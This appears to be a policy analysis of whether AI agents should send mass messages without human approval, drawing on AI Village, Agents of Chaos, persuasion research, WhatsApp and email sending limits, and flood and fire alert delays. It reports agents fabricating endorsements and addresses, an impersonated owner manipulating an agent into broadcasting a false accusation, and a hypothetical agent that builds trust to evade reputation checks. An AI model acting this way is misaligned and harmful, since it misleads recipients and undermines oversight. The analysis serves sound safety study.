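Separately written messages can fail together, although the calculation about replies assumed that they fail independently. In late 2025, four Claude agents at AI Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks, according to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the project's own account. Most of the emails contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

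The agents sent the charity emails because their goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and all four agents set out to promote it. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives declined in separate replies, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Opus 4.1 read its refusal correctly. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that because Heifer had replied politely, it must have read and reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this counted as "social proof". From there the claim grew:

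- Sonnet 4.5 wrote to other charities that Heifer found the tool valuable and had tested its loading speed, which in fact another AI agent had done. At one point it named Heifer's senior director as the tester.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and that one or two more organisations were joining.
- Claude Sonnet 3.7 credited Heifer with praising the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes.
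- Opus 4.1, over tens of emails, arrived at "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

All this time, Opus 4.1's memory had a note of the refusal in the same file as Sonnet 4.5's claim. Tekofsky looked through the agents' recorded reasoning and found no stated intention to lie or exaggerate. Her best explanation is doublethink, in which the models held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

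Counting these emails as a track record would have given a sample of up to 300, but many of the errors in the charity emails had one source. Each email was worded differently, so a filter that looked for identical copies would not have recognised them as a broadcast.

In the emails to games journalists promoting a daily word puzzle, no agent had misread a reply, but agents still invented player numbers, testimonials from teachers and use by "major healthcare organizations nationwide". Most of the agents were accurate at first and began making false claims after five to ten emails. A reviewer who checked only the first five would have seen the most accurate ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, while GPT-5 also sent seven and made up endorsements.

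The damage was small, mainly because the agents were bad at finding addresses. An agent with access to a company's customer database would already have them. Heifer perhaps had the most reason to complain, because other charities saw the agents attach its name to a product it had turned down.

### The thank-you emails

Accuracy was not the main complaint about the emails that AI agents sent on Christmas Day 2025. According to the log that Willison recovered, one agent thanked Anders Hejlsberg, the designer of C#, at 10:14 that morning and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, at 10:28. It wrote to Rob Pike at 10:43 and then started looking for a fourth recipient. Another agent thanked the Carpentries, an educational non-profit, and added that no reply was needed. AI Village itself described hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers, in a summary quoted by It's FOSS in *Co-Creator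 of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*. Pike wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry. Van Rossum and the programmer Dan Abramov also complained, and the agents turned to designing an opt-in scheme instead.

Willison thinks it is wrong for agents to send strangers email that nobody has reviewed. In his view, Tekofsky's article missed this point by focusing on false claims, since agents will obviously make mistakes. He argues that a human should decide whether to contact strangers, partly because he believes an AI agent can never have true agency.

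Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the team hadn't properly faced the question. The agents have email accounts because the project studies how well they do real tasks, such as running a merchandise shop or organising an event, which require contacting people. Binksmith expected the time lost to be minimal, but he conceded that people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted, and that the team should have told the agents to stop when they began writing to organisations about poverty. Gizmodo found the reply breezy and was unconvinced that the experiment was worth it.

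Binksmith is probably right about the time lost. Three hundred emails at a minute each take five hours, spread over hundreds of people. But he is counting only the time lost to one project. Agents with a vague instruction to be kind seem to pick the same few dozen famous programmers. If a thousand such projects each wrote to Pike once a year, he would get almost three of these letters a day, though no single sender would have done much harm.

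Willison's argument is stronger as a point about effort than as one about agency. People send a great deal of unwanted mail, and when a person clicks "approve" on a thousand thank-you letters, that human decision doesn't make the letters any more welcome. Personal letters used to be limited because they took more time to write than to read. An agent removes that limit, and requiring human approval restores it only if approving takes some effort.

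Some of the anger also went to Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment. The emails were signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments from people outraged that the company would contact anyone this way.

### An accusation sent to a whole mailing list

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when somebody means harm, which nobody at AI Village did. Its six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. They had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and largely unrestricted use of their own virtual machines. According to the project's website (Bau Lab, 2026), they acted without human approval for individual actions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break them.

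The eleventh case study took place after those two weeks. Natalie Shapira posed as the owner of an agent named Ash, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. She told Ash that a man called Haman Harasha was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. She instructed it to spread the news as widely as possible by emailing all its contacts and getting other agents to post about it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Ash sent an urgent warning to its full mailing list and beyond. Within minutes, several recipients were asking Shapira about it, and some researchers complained of spam. The Moltbook post failed only because the network had temporarily suspended the account for an unrelated reason.

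This was a single run with one agent on one model. The accused man doesn't exist (his name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", after the villain of the Book of Esther), the recipients who came forward were participants in the research, and the paper doesn't give the size of the list. Several researchers had also tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one found a way. So the case shows that this can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

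The twelfth case study is a useful comparison. In it, a researcher without an owner's authority tried to get the same agent, Ash, to publish a malicious announcement for other agents to read, and Ash refused more than 14 variants of the attack. Anyone reading that record would have thought it hard to manipulate Ash into broadcasting a message. The later request seems to have worked because it appeared to come from the owner and concerned an emergency, which is when a real owner would most want the agent to act fast.

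The harm to a person named in an accusation depends more on who receives it than on how many people do. A false claim sent to fifty of the person's colleagues, neighbours and clients could end their career, even if the same claim might do little harm when sent to a thousand strangers. The people on a contact list mostly know one another or the sender, and they will talk about the accusation.

Locking email alone leaves other channels open. Ash also tried to post on Moltbook, and in 2026 agents attributed to OpenAI posted some 18,000 unauthorised messages on a public wiki, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

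### Persuading many people at once

An agent could also do harm by using a broadcast to change the minds of a large population. Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best evidence of how persuasive current models are. In their experiments on opinions, people in Britain rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI models moved the ratings 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

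The AI's advantage apparently came from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, and it then did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later. After four and a half months, the researchers found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

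In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more covert method by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

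The 21-point result suggests that AI persuasion is powerful once someone has agreed to a conversation, but the 1-point result suggests that it achieves little when the AI has to wait for a chance to persuade. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation.

At scale, however, the smaller effect may matter more. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it, and broadcasts lose most people at the first step. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterms in which chatbots texted voters and 1.7% replied. At that rate, a million voters would yield 17,000 replies. If everyone who replied had the full conversation and moved as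 people did in the experiment, about 3,600 would change their answer. A chatbot that a million people already use, and that shifts them by 1 point, would change 10,000 answers. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that the larger risk of mass persuasion is in chatbots' replies to their users, which a lock on broadcasts would not restrict.

It is unclear how much less persuasive a one-way message is than a conversation. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that tailoring a message to the reader, or letting the reader discuss it with the AI, persuades much better than one generic text. If so, a plain broadcast would be nearly as effective for those who read it. Hackenburg's results suggest it would be less effective, because a text message is too short to include 37 claims.

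Tadepalli argues that none of this has shown up in real politics, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, leans toward the same view. One of Tadepalli's reasons is that Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms and still did worse than the polls predicted. That is weak evidence, since polls miss for many reasons, but the low response rate to the campaign's texts is stronger evidence.

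### A nuisance, or something graver

Most bad broadcasts look mild compared with other actions that organisations usually reserve for people. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). A pointless email to 40,000 people takes each of them perhaps a minute to deal with. That adds up to 667 hours, about four months of one person's work, but nobody on the list loses anything they would remember a week later. It is doubtful that such small losses amount to a grave harm just because there are many of them.

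A message also has a safeguard that a deletion command lacks, because its harm depends mainly on what readers decide to do. They can ignore it, check it or ask a neighbour, and most people ignore most of what they receive. Emergency alerts are the exception, since authorities have spent years teaching people to obey them at once.

A mass message is harder to reverse, however, than damage to a database or a wrong payment. A company can restore a database from a saved copy, and it can often make up for a wrong payment with money. It can't undo a message that 40,000 people have read, and it can't easily find out who acted on the message, so it can't compensate them.

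The severity of the harm from a broadcast therefore depends mostly on its content. A needless boil-water notice wastes people's fuel and time. A notice that wrongly tells people the water is safe again can make them ill, and no later message will undo that. A false accusation may fade from readers' minds as quickly as opinions did in Hackenburg's follow-up, though nobody has tested this. Even if it does, the person accused could lose their job first.

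Permission to write and send broadcasts covers the worst message an agent could send as well as the usual one. An agent that sends a school's lunch menu to 2,000 parents could use the same access to send them an accusation against a teacher. If an agent has permission to delete a particular database, a company can work out the worst case in advance and insure against it. When an agent can write anything, the worst case is whatever the agent, or somebody who has taken control of it, can think of to write.

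## Messaging services that already raise sending limits for good behaviour

Commercial messaging services already let senders earn larger audiences. A business that opens a WhatsApp account may start conversations with 250 people a day. If recipients react well, software raises the limit in steps and eventually removes it, and nobody at WhatsApp approves each message. Anyone who defends a permanent ban on mass messaging by AI agents has to explain why this works, since WhatsApp knows no more about a sender's motives than a company knows about an agent's.

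### How WhatsApp raises its limits

On WhatsApp, only conversations that a business starts count toward its sending limit. When a customer writes or calls, the business can reply freely for 24 hours without using up the limit. Outside that window, it can send only templates, whose wording Meta, WhatsApp's owner, checks in advance.

Meta's *Messaging Limits* defines the limit as the number of different people a business can reach in any 24 hours outside those windows. The limit has five levels.

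| People per 24 hours | What the business must do first |
|---|---|
| 250 | Open an account |
| 2,000 | Verify the business, or deliver 2,000 messages to different people within 30 days using highly rated templates; then pass Meta's analysis of its message quality |
| 10,000 | Keep quality high and use at least half of the 2,000 limit within seven days |
| 100,000 | Keep quality high and use at least half of the 10,000 limit within seven days |
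| Unlimited | Keep quality high and use at least half of the 100,000 limit within seven days |

Quality means how recipients reacted, and nobody checks whether the messages were true. Meta's *Service messages* lists the signals as blocks, reports, mutes, archives and the reasons people give for blocking. The score covers the past seven days and gives recent reactions more weight. Meta's *Template quality rating* explains that each template also has its own rating, which falls if people complain about the template or don't read it.

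Until October 2025, a phone number with a poor rating for seven days dropped to the next lower sending limit. Under the changes in Meta's *Upcoming changes to messaging limits*, a fall in quality no longer lowers the limit. Meta now penalises the template instead. Under the rules in *Template pausing*, it pauses a badly rated template for three hours the first time and six hours the second, and disables it the third time. The business can keep sending its other templates, although repeated problems may eventually affect the phone number too.

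Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform policy and spam enforcement* describes escalating penalties for businesses that break Meta's rules, for instance by sending spam. They begin with a warning, followed by blocks that lengthen from one day to 30, then an indefinite lock that only an appeal can lift, and finally permanent removal. Meta removes scammers immediately.

Meta can also interrupt a large send. It delivers the first messages from a new marketing template, holds the rest while it waits for reactions, and drops them if the reactions are bad. If too few reactions arrive in time, it releases the held messages anyway, because it aims to deliver even these campaigns within about an hour, according to Meta's *Template pacing*. Service notices, which Meta calls utility messages, are exempt from this check unless Meta has recently paused one of the business's utility templates. Meta's *Business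 portfolio pacing* describes a separate check that splits large campaigns into batches for any business that has sent fewer than 500,000 template messages in the past year. Businesses that have sent more are exempt unless Meta is already watching them for suspicious activity.

### From 2,000 people to 100,000 in half a day

A well-behaved sender can climb from a limit of 2,000 people a day to 100,000 in about twelve hours, after writing to at most 6,000 people. Suppose a newly verified business has just received the 2,000 limit and writes to 1,000 people. Meta raises the limit to 10,000 within six hours. The business writes to 5,000 more, and within another six hours its limit may rise to 100,000. The total might be slightly under 6,000, because in a worked example under the older rules, 360dialog's *Capacity, Quality Rating, and Messaging Limits* adds up messages over several days to reach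 the required half of the limit.

A business that skips verification needs about eight days, and it spends nearly all of them sending 250 messages a day until it has delivered 2,000. These best-case times assume that Meta completes its quality analysis at once and that recipients react fast enough to establish a good rating. After five days at 100,000 messages a day, the business would also have passed half a million messages, and the batch checks would no longer apply.

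The verified business has sent only two broadcasts, which is a tiny record for estimating how often it makes honest mistakes. Two clean broadcasts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. Meta could reasonably answer that it has the reactions of 6,000 people. That is a good sample for judging whether people welcome this sender's messages, but a poor one for judging whether the next broadcast will be correct.

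### Amazon's sandbox and the mailbox providers

Amazon SES, the bulk email service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), is stricter with new accounts. According to AWS's *Request production access (Moving out of the Amazon SES sandbox)*, every new account starts in a sandbox, where it can send at most 200 emails a day, and only to addresses or domains that the sender has verified. To leave the sandbox, the customer tells AWS Support what kind of mail it plans to send, gives its website, and confirms that it will email only people who asked for the mail. Staff normally respond within 24 hours.

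Good behaviour in the sandbox counts for little when AWS decides whether to let an account out, because a sandboxed sender can write only to verified addresses. AWS's *Increasing your Amazon SES sending quotas* similarly says, about later increases, that mail sent only to internal recipients gives AWS little idea whether customers want the sender's mail. Once an account is out of the sandbox, AWS may raise its quota automatically if the mail is genuine and wanted, the daily volume regularly comes close to the quota, and few messages bounce or draw complaints. AWS doesn't publish fixed levels as WhatsApp does, so nobody can calculate how long it would take to reach a quota of 100,000.

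According to the *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs*, AWS places an account under review when 0.1% of recipients complain and may stop it from sending at 0.5%. The thresholds for emails that bounce because the address doesn't exist are 5% and 10%. If the sender has a history of good practice, AWS is more inclined to treat a problem as correctable and allow time to fix it.

Mailbox providers, which receive the mail, also set limits. Google's *Email sender guidelines* ask senders to keep the share of messages that people report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. For a broadcast to 40,000 Gmail users, those thresholds are 40 and 120 reports. According to the *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google calculates the rate daily and permanently classifies senders as bulk senders once they have sent about 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts in a day. Bulk senders above 0.3%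 can't get help with delivery problems until they have stayed below that rate for seven days in a row.

Yahoo also uses a complaint limit of 0.3%, according to Palisade's *Yahoo bulk sender requirements*, last checked in July 2026. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* requires domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day to Outlook.com accounts to authenticate their mail, but Microsoft apparently publishes no complaint limit.

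### Why reputation is enough for a shop

These systems can tolerate some bad senders because most of the abuse they deal with is only a nuisance. An unwanted advertisement wastes a few seconds of each reader's time, and the harm adds up gradually over many messages. If a shop annoys its customers, the service can slow it down the next day, and little harm will have been done. A limit of one complaint per thousand makes sense for this kind of harm, but not for messages that could each make people ill.

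A shop also can't easily abandon a ruined account and start again, because it has a name, customers and often a verified legal identity. In terms of the betrayal condition, the future value of its reputation is large, and the gain from one abusive broadcast is a few extra sales. Recipients can report abuse within minutes, and the service can stop the shop from sending. Scammers have much less to lose, and Meta doesn't rely on their concern for their reputation.

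### What changes when the sender is an AI agent

An agent has no legal identity that Meta could verify, so Meta has to verify the company using it instead. This gives the company a good reason to supervise the agent, but the agent has a reason to behave only if it cares about the company's account or about being allowed to keep sending.

Feedback from recipients is still fast, but it mainly measures irritation. A household that believes a false boil-water notice has no reason to block the water company. Meta marks templates down when few people read them, but many people would probably read a frightening notice. The checks are still useful because they would catch an agent that pestered people with pointless messages, as the AI Village agents did at Christmas.

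A harmful message to a small group could also go unnoticed in the company's ordinary traffic. Suppose an agent sends 40,000 emails to Gmail users in a day, all routine except for fifty that accuse a colleague of something. Even if all fifty recipients report the message as spam, the day's spam rate is 0.125%, which is above the level Google recommends but well below the level at which it withholds help.

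Withdrawing a raised limit is useful against a sender that does harm gradually, but it comes too late against a patient agent. Like the enemy in Sobel's model, such an agent could build a reputation by sending welcome messages for a year, then use it to send one harmful broadcast. It would sacrifice nothing during that year, because the company wanted those messages sent anyway. Meta lets its largest senders deliver 1,000 messages a second, so the broadcast could reach 40,000 households in 40 seconds. A three-hour pause afterwards would only prevent further messages.

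The patient agent would also face fewer checks. Meta sends campaigns in batches so that it can catch a bad one partway through, but it normally stops doing this once a business has sent half a million messages. This is sensible for shops, since a long record makes an abusive campaign less likely and the batches cause delays. But a strategic agent would face weaker safeguards just when it could gain the most.

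Mailbox providers look for one sign that a sender's good reputation is being abused, a sudden jump in volume. Yahoo's *FAQs* warn that a spike can get a sender flagged as compromised, and Google advises against suddenly doubling previous volumes. Watching for spikes would help against an attacker who hijacks an account that normally sends little, but not against an agent that already writes to 40,000 people every week and changes only the wording of its messages.

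Even at the unlimited level, a business on WhatsApp can start conversations only with templates. A good record lets it message more people but never lets it write those opening messages freely. Email has no such restriction, so it is a fuller example of earned autonomy and a more dangerous one to copy.

Both services also reward senders for using more of the sending limits they already have, which suits a growing shop better than a water company. A water company that sends five emergency notices a year would rarely satisfy WhatsApp's seven-day rule. It could qualify by sending thousands of meter-reading reminders, but then the higher limit for its emergency broadcasts would be based mostly on those reminders. An agent told to raise the limit would also have a reason to send unnecessary reminders.

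### The company's record and the agent's

Meta and the mailbox providers judge the company, and they don't need to know whether a manager, an ordinary program or an AI agent wrote a message. Since October 2025, all the phone numbers in a company's WhatsApp account have shared one limit. If the company has already earned a limit of 100,000 people, a number it registers for a new agent can reach that many on its first day. Under the old rules, the new number would have started at 250.

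Email works in a similar way. When Google decides whether a company is a bulk sender, it counts all the mail from the company's main domain, the part of the address that identifies the company. Nylas, which provides email accounts for AI agents, notes in *What is Domain Warm-Up* that these accounts both build and rely on the reputation of the customer's domain. tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Outbox Is Your Next Deliverability Incident* (2026) describes email reputation as a resource the whole organisation shares, and warns that one bad batch can make all the organisation's other email harder to deliver for weeks. If the water company's agent sent a careless newsletter, the company's next warning could land in people's spam folders.

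Companies can partly separate the records. In August 2025, Amazon SES began letting customers divide an account into "tenants", each with its own bounce and complaint rates. AWS's *Amazon SES introduces tenant isolation with automated reputation policies* (2025) says that the service can automatically pause one tenant while the others keep sending. A company could give each agent its own tenant to see whose messages drew complaints. But AWS's *Client vetting best practices for Amazon SES customers managing multiple client accounts* notes that providers such as Gmail judge senders mainly by domain. The tenant's record would also stay the same when the company replaced the model behind the agent.

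Meta decides how many people the water company may contact on WhatsApp, but the company decides whether its agent needs a manager's approval to contact them. The company can keep that requirement forever, even if its WhatsApp account has no sending limit. WhatsApp's levels therefore show that an outside party can manage large numbers of senders by reputation when the usual harm is small, but not that a company should let its own agent send broadcasts without approval.

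A company's excellent rating doesn't prove that its agent no longer needs approval if managers approved every message while the company earned that rating. Recipients reacted only to the messages the managers let through, so an agent whose managers rejected one draft in ten could have the same rating as an agent whose drafts were all fine. To tell the two apart, the company would have to look at the rejected drafts, which Meta never sees.

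## What compulsory approval would cost alerts, outage notices, recalls and customer service

If a company requires a person to approve every message, each message is delayed and the company has to employ people to read them. A flood warning becomes less useful with every minute of delay. A help desk that answers 100,000 questions a month can tolerate a minute's delay on each, but it may not have the staff to read every answer.

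| Use | Who starts the exchange | How fast it must go | What varies between recipients | What silence costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency alert | A public authority | Minutes, sometimes seconds | Little beyond the place and what to do there | Lives |
| Outage notice | A utility or cloud provider | Tens of minutes | The area and the expected repair time | Jammed phone lines, and danger for people who need power for medical equipment |
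| Recall | A manufacturer | Days or weeks for most products | The model and the remedy | People go on using something dangerous |
| Customer service | The customer | Seconds to hours | Nearly everything | One person has no answer |

### Kerr County, 4 July 2025

People often cite the flood in Kerr County, Texas, as a case where an alert waited for approval. Between 7 and 12 inches of rain fell near the source of the Guadalupe River, most of it within three hours, and the river at Hunt rose 29 feet in three hours, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The flood killed 119 people in the county, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp.

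Federal warnings had been going out for hours. The National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m. that set off alerts on mobile phones and weather radios, according to KSAT's *Flood timeline* (2025). CBS News' *Some Texas flood alerts were delayed as officials waited for authorization* counted 22 federal warnings for the area, including one at 4:03 a.m. that told people to seek higher ground immediately. But it was the middle of the night, phone reception along the river was poor, and some people who saw the warnings didn't worry because the river floods so often.

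The county also had its own alert system, CodeRED, which sends texts, emails and recorded calls. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter radioed the sheriff's dispatchers to ask whether they could send a CodeRED alert telling people in Hunt to find higher ground. A dispatcher answered that a supervisor would have to approve it. Lee Pool, chief of Hunt's volunteer fire department, later said he had made the request, according to The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials’ messages show lack of information* (2025). Floodwater had cut off the road on both sides of him.

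News reports have put the delay that followed at 40 minutes, 72 minutes, 90 minutes and nearly six hours. The figures differ partly because they refer to different messages.

The 40-minute figure comes from the sheriff, Larry Leitha, who told state legislators that a sergeant approved the request at 4:23 and that the alert went out at 5:01, as Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* and other outlets reported. Records from Kerrville, the city downstream, give the time as 5:02. The message told anyone in the Hunt area near Highway 39 or the river to evacuate or get to higher ground. The Texas Tribune later obtained county records that list an almost identical message at 4:40, reaching 1,113 people (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2026). That would make the delay about 18 minutes. None of these accounts explains the difference.

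The 72-minute figure ends at 5:34, the time of the earliest alert KSAT (2025) could confirm. But that alert only told people that a flash flood warning covered their address, according to KSAT's *Kerr County leaders not ready to answer questions on delayed CodeRED Alert*. It apparently relayed a federal warning and was not the evacuation message Pool had asked for.

The 90-minute figure dates from the first week, before the sheriff had given any times. *Kerr County officials waited 90 minutes to send emergency alert after requested* (Rosenfeld, Kofsky and Romero, 2025) used it and also reported a delay of nearly six hours, because some residents received nothing until after 10 a.m. A 90-minute delay would put the first alert at about 5:52, but one resident had saved an earlier message. The wait until 10 was real for those residents, but it was a failure to reach them and is weak evidence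 of how long approval took. Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County has an emergency alert system* (2025) reproduces one of the late messages, which warned of a further rise in the river that morning.

### One minute to approve, up to 38 to send

If the sheriff's times are right, the sergeant took one minute to approve the alert and the dispatchers took 38 to send it. Two dispatchers were on duty. In the 39 minutes after Pool's request, they handled 19 calls for help and 168 radio transmissions, or one call or transmission every 12 or 13 seconds, according to KXXV's *Kerr County sheriff details timeline for early hours of July 4 floods*. One minute after the sergeant approved the alert, a deputy reported hearing children screaming in the river. Presumably nobody had time to write and send the message.

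The one-minute figure is weaker evidence than the rest because it comes from the sheriff's account of his own office. KSAT's *One month after Hill Country flooding* (2025) noted that the station had seen no records of any alert before 5:34. The Kerrville records support his account of when the alert was sent but can't confirm when it was approved.

An AI agent could have saved most of those minutes without permission to broadcast. It could have drafted the alert from Pool's request and sent it to the sergeant, whose approval would have released it directly. The alert would then have gone out at 4:23.

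An agent could have sped up the warning mainly by noticing the danger early, whether or not it needed approval. The manager of a riverside inn had warned of flooding shortly before 3 a.m., and by 3:30 a family was on a roof asking for a helicopter. An agent following these calls might have warned Hunt at 3:30, almost an hour before anyone asked for an alert. If it needed approval, it could have drafted the warning and asked the sergeant at 3:30. The approval requirement would have added only the time between the agent's request and the sergeant's answer.

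That time depends heavily on who is allowed to answer. The county judge, who heads emergency management in Kerr County, was asleep at a lake house near Austin until some time between 5 and 6 a.m. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported from the legislative hearing that the emergency management coordinator was ill at home and woke at about 5:30. The sheriff was asleep until a deputy contacted him at 4:20. If only the judge or the coordinator could have approved the alert, Pool's request would have waited at least 38 minutes, and probably more than an hour, before either of them read it.

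Relying on the sergeants for approval would also have been risky. Floodwater had trapped one of them by 4:08, and another lost her vehicle and nearly drowned. A county that requires approval therefore needs several people in different places who can give it.

Nobody knows how many lives an earlier alert would have saved. KSAT's timeline puts the river's crest at Hunt at 4:35, and callers from Camp Mystic were already stranded at 3:57. An alert at 4:23 would have come too late for many of the people who died. An alert at 3:30 would have had a better chance of saving them, if they had woken up and believed it.

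These times also leave out any reluctance to approve an alert. *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (Keller and Boone, 2026) reports that officials in Kerr County said they had been reluctant to "cry wolf". A person who can approve an alert can also refuse it or wait for a clearer sign. The requirement exists so that someone can do this when the agent is wrong, but when the agent is right, the hesitation could do far more harm than the minute it takes to read the draft.

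The river flooded again in July 2026. The county sent four wireless alerts, having sent none the year before, and new sirens sounded. Two people died across the region. Officials credited the warnings, which probably helped, but the rain also fell over several days, much of it in daylight, and people remembered the previous summer's flood. Comparing the two years can't show how much each of these factors mattered.

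In 2026, some of the sirens needed nobody's approval because rising water set them off automatically. River Sentry, a private company, had installed 104 of these along the river. Like automatic earthquake alerts, which have only seconds to spare, they work under a standing authorisation that doesn't depend on a track record. A rule that a good track record can never unlock mass communication would therefore not affect them.

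### What it costs to have someone awake

Quick approval at four in the morning requires someone who is awake and has the authority to approve. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time jobs. If a water company sends five emergency notices a year and the staff in that post do nothing else, each notice requires 1,752 hours on duty.

In practice, the person who approves messages nearly always has other duties. A large utility already has people in its control room all night, and approving five messages a year would add almost nothing to their work. A rural county with two dispatchers has much less staff time to spare, and none during a disaster. Compulsory approval is therefore easiest for organisations that already employ a night shift, and hardest for the small authorities that would gain most from an agent's help.

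If nobody answers the agent's request to send an alert within, say, five minutes, the request could go to a second person, and then to a neighbouring county or the state. This is safer than letting the agent send the alert itself after the deadline, which would allow it to broadcast without approval whenever the approvers are overwhelmed. An agent could misuse that permission just by waiting, and an attacker could try to keep the approvers busy.

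### The late orders for west Altadena

In the Eaton Fire of January 2025, the public waited much longer than in Kerr County, and approval was an even smaller part of the reason. The fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on 7 January in a canyon above Altadena, near Los Angeles. The county ordered the first neighbourhoods east of Lake Avenue to evacuate at 7:26 p.m. The neighbourhoods west of the avenue received no order until 3:25 a.m., about nine hours after the fire began, and parts of southwest Altadena waited until almost 6 a.m., according to FireRescue1's *Report criticizes L.A. County wildfire response*. FireRescue1 also reported that all 17 deaths confirmed in the first weeks were in western areas with late orders.

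Los Angeles County's summary of the official after-action review divides the last part of the delay into steps. At 2:18 a.m. commanders heard on the radio that the fire was moving west along the foothills, and they began choosing zones to evacuate. At about 3:00 they passed their instructions to the county's emergency operations centre, and staff there sent the orders at 3:25. Choosing the zones and passing them on took about 42 minutes, and preparing and sending the message took about 25 more.

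Little of this time seems to have been spent waiting for someone to approve a finished message. People were working out which zones to include, sending the list from the command post to the operations centre, and preparing the alert. Software could do much of that in a minute or two, and a commander could still approve the result. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found no single point of failure, but it did find that the emergency management office had 37 full-time staff and needed more. It also found that the county's policies contradicted one another about who could decide on an evacuation, and approval is bound to be slow if people don't know whose approval they need.

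The much longer wait came before 2:18, while commanders did not believe the west was in immediate danger. High winds had grounded all aircraft since 6:45 p.m., so nobody could see the fire from above. An agent that read every emergency call might have noticed the repeated reports of fire west of Lake Avenue, which began at 10:50 p.m. A building there was certainly burning at 12:55 a.m.

However, none of the addresses in the earliest calls appears in the state's later list of damaged buildings. An agent that ordered an evacuation at 10:50 would have been acting on poor evidence, even though the order would have made people safer. It would be hard to train an agent, or a fire chief, on that example, because an agent that treats every such call as grounds for evacuation will evacuate many neighbourhoods that never burn.

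Whether anyone raised the alarm earlier is still in dispute. The review originally reported that fire staff in the field recalled suggesting, shortly before midnight, that the whole foothill area be evacuated, and that commanders did not remember this. A second inquiry, Los Angeles County's *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), found text messages from that time that named only two zones in Sierra Madre, to the east. It concluded that commanders had not failed to request the western orders sooner. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) then amended the passage without changing its findings. The second inquiry should be read with some caution because the fire department requested it, although the investigators checked recollections against phone records and dispatch logs.

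In Altadena, two investigations had to reconstruct a phone call that the people on it remembered differently. An agent that had to ask for approval would at least have left a timestamped written request.

Approving evacuation messages takes little time. The county issued 158 evacuation notifications for the Eaton Fire. At two minutes each, approving them would have taken a little over five hours, and less in practice, because one decision often covered a dozen zones.

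### Outage notices

Most people can wait a little longer for an outage notice than for an emergency alert, and the large cloud companies publish enough detail to measure the wait. When Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, AWS posted its first notice 23 minutes later. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began to fail at 11:20 UTC on 18 November 2025 and posted its first notice 28 minutes later. Google Cloud took about an hour on 12 June 2025 because the failure had also disabled its status page.

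Two minutes of approval would have added less than a tenth to any of these delays. That share would grow if agents sped up the other steps. If an agent spotted a fault and drafted a notice in three minutes, a two-minute approval would make up 40% of the total wait. Managers would then see approval as the main obstacle, even though customers would be getting the news far sooner than before.

Customers who haven't been told about an outage tend to call. Suppose a fault cuts off 40,000 homes, and 5% of them would call during the first hour if they heard nothing. That is about 33 calls a minute, so a two-minute approval would lead to about 67 extra calls. This is a nuisance for the call centre but a weak reason to remove the approver. The same two minutes matter more to a household with a ventilator or a home dialysis machine, which is a reason for the utility to contact those homes separately.

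Legal deadlines for such notices also leave time for a person to approve them. Under federal rules, American phone companies must tell emergency call centres about an outage that may affect them within 30 minutes of discovering it. Water suppliers have up to 24 hours to warn customers of the most urgent hazards, such as *E. coli* in the tap water, though they must do it sooner if they can. A ten-minute approval would use a third of the phone companies' limit and less than 1% of the water suppliers'. The water company with bacteria in its reservoir should not take the full day, since people are drinking the water in the meantime.

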